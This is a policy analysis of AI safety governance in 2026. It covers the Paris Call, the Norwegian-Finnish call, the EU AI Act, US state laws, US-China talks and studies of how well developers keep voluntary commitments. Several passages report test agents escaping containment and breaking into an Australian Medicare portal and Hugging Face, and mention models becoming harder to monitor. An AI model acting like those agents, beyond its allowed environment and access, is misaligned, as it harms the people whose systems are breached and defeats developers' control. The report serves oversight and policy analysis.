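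Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of governments that signed tripled, and the texts contained less about danger. Supporters of small coalitions can fairly point out that the most specific promises came from Seoul, where the groups were smallest. But size is only one possible cause. France and India wanted to talk about investment and development, and the United States had changed presidents between Seoul and Paris. The summits also had no permanent secretariat, so each host could drop what the previous one had started.

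### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 has a more durable arrangement, which grew out of its 2023 Hiroshima summit. It adopted principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the principles, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, developers should find and reduce risks throughout development and combine their own tests with independent external ones.

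In December 2024 Italy, which then chaired the G7, announced that members had finished designing a way for companies to report on their compliance, according to CISAC's *Sommet de Paris 2025 pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The OECD has run it since February 2025. Participating companies answer standard questions about how they identify risks, test and protect their models, and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its first analysis, in September 2025, covered 20 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

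This is a joint instrument in that governments wrote the questions and companies answer them. It makes developers easier to compare, and it has continued under several G7 presidencies. But taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

### What the signatories of the Paris Call undertake

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the meeting followed up on talks between G7 leaders and AI companies at Évian in June. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign the resulting text. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that nobody officially represented the EU. This absence is odd for a meeting about common rules, because the EU has some of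 the few binding ones.

In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "commit" to some things but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others.

Developers commit to:

- disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks;
- support evaluation by qualified outsiders, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements;
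- build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use;
- work on a clear governance structure with enough resources and independent oversight.

They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that anyone with a model's weights can use to stop it from refusing harmful requests, but they don't say what they will do about it.

The shutdown clause is the most useful of these because it covers the stage at which the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins happened. But the ability to stop an agent helps little until somebody notices what it is doing. The evaluation clause is weaker than it sounds because it refers to existing arrangements. Anthropic signed the Paris Call two months after it withheld early access to Mythos 5.1 from Britain's institute, and it could withhold access again without clearly breaking its word.

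Governments commit to offering whistleblowers secure, confidential channels so that they can report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. They also recognize that their laws need to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Mia Mottley wanted something similar for a hacked Barbadian bank, though recognizing the need for such laws falls far short of paying compensation.

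All the signatories promise to "ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight. This is the strongest sentence in the text, and it could give a private standard real force if a government recognized it. The promise has no effect where no authority has set or recognized a standard.

The signatories still have to write the common framework for evaluating frontier models, decide what will go into the public repository of results, and agree on how to classify incidents. They see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early warning signs, but have set no deadline for reporting them. They have agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

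The number of states that had signed the Paris call almost tripled in eleven days, while no additional developer seems to have signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's research organization LawZero. The next day's Dutch version adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, which had all attended the meeting, and leaves out Sakana AI. By 20 November there were 17 states and ten developers, according to the UN's count in Global Issues.

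The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among its urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The omission may be a clerical error, but verification is also the priority that would burden developers the most.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit, thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. She notes that the text contains no shared limits on risk and that Google, Meta and China have not signed. According to Libnanews, the French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties.

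CeSIA's criticism is right about the current text, because a developer could sign the Paris Call, judge for itself that a very dangerous model was safe enough, and release it. But Macron presented his efforts as the beginning of regulation, and governments can build on the clause on national standards. France could answer the criticism most convincingly by setting or recognizing a standard under that clause that includes a limit on risk.

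### The Norwegian-Finnish call

Seven weeks earlier, Norway and Finland had asked only political leaders to sign their statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is about a page long, asks companies to have transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and to give evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organizations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

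Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA. The comparison suggests inspectors, although the proposal's wording about enabling verification is vaguer. The proposal also shows that a coalition need not be a rival to the UN. The signatories want to set the direction as a group and then have the UN's members build the institution, and António Guterres welcomed the call the day it launched, according to Asianet Newsable.

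The first signatories came from 20 states and the European Commission. They included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Türkiye as well as Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada and Singapore, so support extended beyond rich Western countries. Hindustan Times reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. By 20 November the total had reached 32 states and the Commission. Of the six states that first signed the Paris Call, all but France had already signed this one.

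Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organization in Berlin, thinks such initiatives distract from quicker remedies. In Cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to make developers liable. He expects the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

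Spielkamp has a point about the delay, and the call doesn't stop signatories from bringing prosecutions now. But existing law may not cover as much as he hopes, as the Medicare case suggests. His remedy also depends on the EU and the United States, so most of the call's signatories would have to wait for others to act.

The IPS Journal article, by contrast, argues that the institution proposed in the call should do more. It proposes adding mandatory risk registries, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. It also argues that evaluations should cover AI's effects on people's lives, such as their work and mental health, as well as whether humans keep control of it.

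Norway plans to continue this work when it chairs the digital cooperation of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, with frontier AI safety as its main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight countries signed the call at its launch, so they might agree on a common incident report long before the UN does.

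The table compares the two texts.

| | Paris Call | Norwegian-Finnish call |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Governments, developers and a few civil society groups; 17 states and 10 developers by 20 November | Political leaders only; 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November |
| What developers must do | Disclose known risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, and be able to shut models down, even during training | Test every model before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access (a request, since no developer signed) |
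| What governments must do | Protect whistleblowers; help write a common evaluation framework; recognize that liability law needs work | Coordinate standards, share incident reports and spread expertise to all regions |
| Who checks | National authorities, against standards they have set or recognized, and outside evaluators | Independent evaluators; perhaps later an international institution |
| What level of danger is too high | The text does not address this | The text refers to capability thresholds but sets none |

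The Norwegian-Finnish call demands more, but some of the companies that would have to comply have signed the Paris Call. Their support may be connected to its softer rule on testing. The Norwegian-Finnish call asks for tests before a release, while the shutdown promise in the Paris Call extends to training.

### The scientists' letter

In October about 400 scientists called in an open letter for a body that would set standards for containment and keep a registry of incidents. Containment means keeping an AI agent inside the environment where its developer is testing it.

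This request is narrower than those in either government text, and a coalition could probably meet it sooner. Engineers can write a containment standard without first agreeing on how much risk from AI is acceptable in general, because almost nobody defends letting test agents into other people's computers. The standard would also directly address the failure behind the Hugging Face attack. A registry would help other developers learn from such failures and give outsiders figures that only companies have now. Like a UN warning service, it would need national reporting laws to support it.

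### Britain's G20 plan and the Dumfries House Principles

Britain wants to take the subject to a larger group, the G20, whose presidency it takes over in January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted to use the presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI. World leaders would approve it at the Manchester summit in November 2027, the Associated Press reported. Burnham's central demand is that humans stay in control of the technology. At the Paris meeting, he had offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute.

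The G20 is attractive because its members include the United States, China and India, as well as the EU and the African Union, so it covers nearly all frontier developers and a large share of their customers with far fewer negotiators than the UN. But it works by consensus, and its declarations aren't binding. If Burnham insists on an agreement that everybody accepts, Washington can weaken or block it. He could get a stricter text from a "coalition of the willing" within the G20, but probably without the United States. The Manchester meeting would also fall in the same month as Guterres's deadline for a UN framework. Negotiators could share drafts between the two efforts, or governments could use each as a reason to wait for the other.

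Britain can also bring people together through the monarchy. King Charles III hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in the autumn and again at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. That day the Ditchley Foundation, a charity, published ten principles from the first meeting. Under these principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must always control it. Developers should also deal with unintended consequences, including possible existential risks. The principles also cover the environment and work "that contributes to human dignity".

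Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey's AI institute told the Associated Press that Britain can convene such meetings partly because it is not competing with the United States and China. The guests included representatives of Google DeepMind and Nvidia, neither of which is on the published lists of the Paris Call's signatories. But the principles require less of companies than the Paris Call would, because a company can support all ten without giving an evaluator access or reporting an incident to anyone.

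## The case for leaving the rules to national governments

A company can ignore principles it has signed, but it can be taken to court for ignoring a statute. Only states, and the EU with the powers its members have given it, can pass laws and punish those who break them. Supporters of national rules add that voters can remove a government whose rules are too weak or too strict, but they don't elect UN officials or the board of an industry group.

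American voters may have started to use this power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's midterm elections, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. But people vote on many issues at once, and Australians can't vote in the United States even if an American AI agent hacks their government.

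Those who want national rules disagree about what the rules should be. The EU and several American states have passed binding laws for frontier developers. Donald Trump's administration also insists that AI is a matter for national governments, but has chosen to impose few requirements.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act regulates frontier models as "general-purpose AI models". Since August 2025, anyone who provides such a model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks. They must protect the models from theft and report serious incidents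 to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or in some other way. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were also among the first signatories. In the summer of 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta declined to sign any of it, but the Act still applies to both companies.

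Under the safety chapter, each developer writes its own framework and decides how much risk it will accept. The code therefore has some of the weakness of a voluntary commitment, though a public authority can now question the developer's choices.

The Commission gained this authority on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the main powers by article. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to do so (Article 92), order a company to fix a problem (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also restrict access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), which might cost a large developer more than the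 fine.

Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. On 6 November the Commission wrote again to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

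In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says a second round of questions was necessary because, although the companies do report incidents, the Commission still has no overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She thinks this is partly because the companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

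The Act's coverage of models still in testing is also disputed. According to Punto Informatico, some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Companies may challenge this interpretation in court. Even if the Commission wins, it could punish an escape but might not be able to require better containment beforehand.

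In an open letter, three civil society groups, several researchers and members of the European Parliament urge EU leaders to use all available powers, up to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal right to check these claims and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, but it will also need enough engineers.

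### California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, is lighter than the EU's. According to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), the largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids developers to make false statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small amount for a frontier developer.

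One clause is useful despite the small fines. It requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Most rules on AI products apply only from release, but this one covers models that only the company's own staff are using.

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend within two months how to strengthen the law, and to advance work on a "kill switch" for rogue models. Fladgate reports that he accused the federal government of "abject failure" and urged Congress to make California's framework a national minimum.

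New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

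These laws matter beyond their states because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California. But a state cannot conduct foreign policy, and Congress could still override its AI law.

### Why the US administration rejects international rules

The administration's objection to UN involvement was already clear in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Scientific Panel. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, and only Paraguay voted with it. According to AP (2026), America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Panel's Russian member.

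The American representatives gave several reasons, beginning with sovereignty, according to the UN's record of the debate, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). They also called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". They argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that will determine which countries are strongest. Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, added that authoritarian governments could influence international bodies and use them to promote surveillance. She said the United States would cooperate with "like-minded nations" instead.

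The overreach argument is weak against the Panel, which can only summarize research, not prescribe policy. The worry about authoritarian influence is more serious if a UN body is to write norms, because governments that use AI to monitor their citizens would have votes. The EU supports the Panel but shares the US concern about this influence. It joined the United States in objecting to the Russian draft on AI governance that a UN committee approved in November, EconoTimes reported.

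Trump put the case more bluntly on 14 September, when he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month, he dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" in a speech to the General Assembly. By November he acknowledged some danger. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that require care. He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* gives one of his main reasons, that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

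The administration still intervenes in what developers do. It negotiated the White House accord, and its export-control order in June took two Anthropic models offline. Gadinis also recounts that Anthropic limited its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April and widened access in July only after the federal government approved. The administration decides case by case and writes few general rules. This lets it act quickly, but developers can't know in advance what it will allow, and other countries can't count on it to protect them.

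Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that a new American agency would be more predictable. He argues that after the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause on AI until there is a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release, and the Treasury wants an industry body that reports to one of its officials. Under each proposal, the president could dismiss the person in charge. This might please people who value accountability to voters, but it would make the safety standard for the world's leading models depend heavily on who won the last American election.

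### Huang and Zuckerberg against a coordinated slowdown

Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave the administration's light approach some industry support. When Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down together, Zuckerberg replied that laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace and don't need to be coordinated. Huang called warnings about human extinction unscientific and opposed new AI regulation. But Fladgate reports that he also said a laboratory that cannot contain its experiments should shut down and not ship unsafe products.

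Zuckerberg is right that a dangerous product can ruin its maker. His argument is less convincing about harm to outsiders, because Australia would have paid for most of the damage if the agent in its Medicare portal had been destructive. Huang's position is stricter than it sounds, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all confirmed containment failures in September. If such a failure is reason enough to shut down, somebody has to decide how serious it must be, and Huang would rather not have new regulation set that threshold.

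Another argument concerns competition and doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulation. He thought this might look like "moat digging", in which the leading companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. A government can reduce this danger by deciding for itself how quickly to introduce rules, but only if it is willing to regulate.

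### China's UN policy and its own organization

China officially favours the approach that the United States rejects. It voted for the Panel's members, and in the same debate the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries at the UN, asked for "comprehensive international frameworks". At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He wants laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

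China's binding rules for AI are still national. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow them, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules largely concern the content of a model's output, including on politics. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that China or the United States had committed itself to the UN's latest plan, a framework that António Guterres wants within a year.

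China is also building an organization outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will be based (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). According to the Arabic news site Arab48, the founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

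Guterres attended the ceremony, and under the agreement WAICO will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists its other aims, which are general: cooperation, global governance, and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI for everyone's benefit. None of these aims requires WAICO to test models or set limits on dangerous capabilities. The signing was only the first formal step, since states normally have to ratify such an agreement before an organization can start work.

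WAICO could complement the UN by giving poorer countries expertise and computing power. It could also become a rival, because the host country of an international organization often strongly influences its agenda. Lovelace's remark about like-minded nations and China's choice of Shanghai suggest that both powers prefer to cooperate on AI in groups they can lead.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have also begun to talk directly about AI, an idea that came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two sides first met on AI in September, during a round of trade talks. In *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) had described the planned meeting as the first official talks between them devoted only to AI since Trump returned to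 office.

After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel. Neither explained how it would work. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other.

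In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more ambitious agenda. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. China's account of the meeting mentions cooperation and human control, but according to EconoTimes it describes no specific safety mechanism.

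The two governments remain rivals. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. The safety talks can continue despite this rivalry, as arms control talks did during the Cold War, but neither side is likely to tell the other much about its best models.

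Practical problems could also hold the talks back. For an earlier meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans chose technical experts while the Chinese chose political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the two leaders need agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, or they will end up with "a channel rather than a process". The Americans may have an advantage in setting the agenda. An analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, criticises China for not publicly setting out clear objectives for the talks.

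### What national law can and cannot do

A law gives outsiders rights that a pledge does not. On 2 December the EU banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), anyone can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Paris Call gives victims no comparable remedy if a signatory breaks its word.

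National law can also bind a foreign company. The AI Act covers any provider that supplies the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. This works because developers don't want to lose a market as large as Europe. If Barbados passed the same law, it would have much less power to enforce it, particularly against a company that had never sold anything there.

The law of the developer's own country is therefore the most effective, and the countries that host frontier developers can decide how well people elsewhere are protected. California requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but not to foreign governments. An American president who thinks safety warnings are a hoax can decline to add further requirements, and people in other countries cannot vote him out.

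Even governments with strong laws need some common rules. A developer may soon have to report one escaped agent under European, Californian, New York and Australian laws, which set different deadlines and define reportable incidents differently. The EU has the most powerful AI law of these jurisdictions, but Virkkunen is still seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, because incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders.

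National governments could still enforce such an agreement. Gadinis describes a similar arrangement in accounting. Professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international accounting standards, and ran it privately for decades. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, refused to recognize the committee's standards until the committee became independent of the industry that funded it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use its successor's standards. The United States has kept its own standards, which a similar independent board writes. Countries could likewise adopt a common AI standard and enforce it with their own penalties, though a dangerous model can cause harm much faster than a misleading balance sheet.

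Governments still need common norms even though the United States prefers few rules. Trump opposes global regulation, but his treasury secretary wants China to warn the United States about serious AI incidents and to compare methods of testing models. To do this, the two governments must agree on what counts as a serious incident and a good test, whether or not they call that a norm. They can agree without the UN, but their arrangement would cover only the two of them. If an American AI agent broke into a bank in Barbados, neither would have to warn the Barbadian government.

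## Whether developers keep voluntary safety promises

Until governments agree on common rules, people in Barbados and most other countries depend on developers to keep their safety promises. If developers reliably do, outside rules add less, and the case for letting the industry set its own standards is much stronger.

Studies of voluntary safety promises often merge three questions: whether a company published the document it promised, whether it did what it promised, and whether anyone outside the company checked. The answers can differ, because a developer can publish an excellent policy and ignore it, or follow a policy without outsiders being able to tell. Anyone can check whether a document was published, but most of the evidence on the other two questions is inside the companies.

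### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the model weights, share information about risks and help people recognize AI-generated images and audio.

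Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases and settled the rest with their co-authors.

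The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This mildly supports the case for industry bodies, but it doesn't show that the Forum improved its members' behaviour, because companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join.

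Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%; the individual scores fit the lower figure. A company could protect its weights very well and still score zero, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security arrangements, and only one of the eight commitments required them to report anything publicly.

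The rubric can also be too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or audio got full marks. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to the same US government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

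The study therefore measures whether companies have published evidence that they acted. This goes further than counting documents, but it doesn't directly observe what they did. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, for example, but they would probably have advertised that without the commitments.

Wang and colleagues recount that MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their record a year after they signed, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found evidence of testing, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

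### The Seoul frameworks

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published a framework. Six had not, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower.

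The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, was harsher in February 2025, just after the deadline. In a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), it concluded that most of the sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, although the last two are on METR's list of publishers. The findings are compatible because METR records only whether a document exists, whereas the Midas Project asked whether each company had done everything it promised. METR's count also came ten months later.

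Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the commitments in the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies could do much better by copying their competitors, even if nuclear power may seem an unfair benchmark for such a young industry. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

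The study covers only what companies wrote, so it doesn't count anything a developer does beyond what its framework requires. Its most useful finding is that most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to consider a step, which also matters in court because California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

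The signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out their commitments, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The best recent overview is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. It lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. For Anthropic's rating, it cites the company's own answer to a survey. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework two years after Seoul.

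None of these studies tests whether companies kept their most important Seoul promise, which was to not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. An outsider would need a company's test results to begin checking.

### What the AI Safety Index can detect

The Index covers much more than promises. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A+ to F in the areas they knew. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

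Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Small changes in a company's score between editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in that index to a C in a later edition, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, and the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators in between. xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss, though the company stopped answering the institute's survey and may have lost marks for that.

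The survey matters because the institute relies on what companies disclose, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company may therefore get a worse grade for becoming more secretive, even if it is no less safe, or a better grade than it deserves by exaggerating. Openness can also change quickly. Among the six companies that Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* has scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but fifth and sixth in 2025.

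The grades also predate most of the events that made 2026 unusual. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about two weeks before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. The Index seems better at identifying missing rules than at detecting violations of existing ones. For the indicator on reporting serious incidents, the institute recorded from OpenAI's survey response that the company had no written requirement to notify any external body. When OpenAI later found the breach, it had to work out whom to tell and when.

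The reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing ended only after a period of broad internal use, which left the risks of that use largely unassessed.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI ignored the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral objected that the Index penalizes companies that publish their model weights, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable complaint about some indicators, such as protection against tampering, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

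Axios also notes that several reviewers are known for their worries about advanced AI. Their views probably affect the "existential safety" grades, none of which was above D+, more than they affect findings about whether a policy exists. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, says the survey is already influencing discussions inside the companies.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

A company can also avoid keeping a promise by changing it. The Index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

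Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reviewers describe the result as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. They say OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

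A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while others continue, a less careful one may take the lead. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure also misleads people, so replacing it with one the company means to keep may be more honest.

But the old pledge mattered most when competitors kept going, since pausing is easy if everyone else has stopped. If each developer's restraint depends on what the others do, the least careful company influences them all. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

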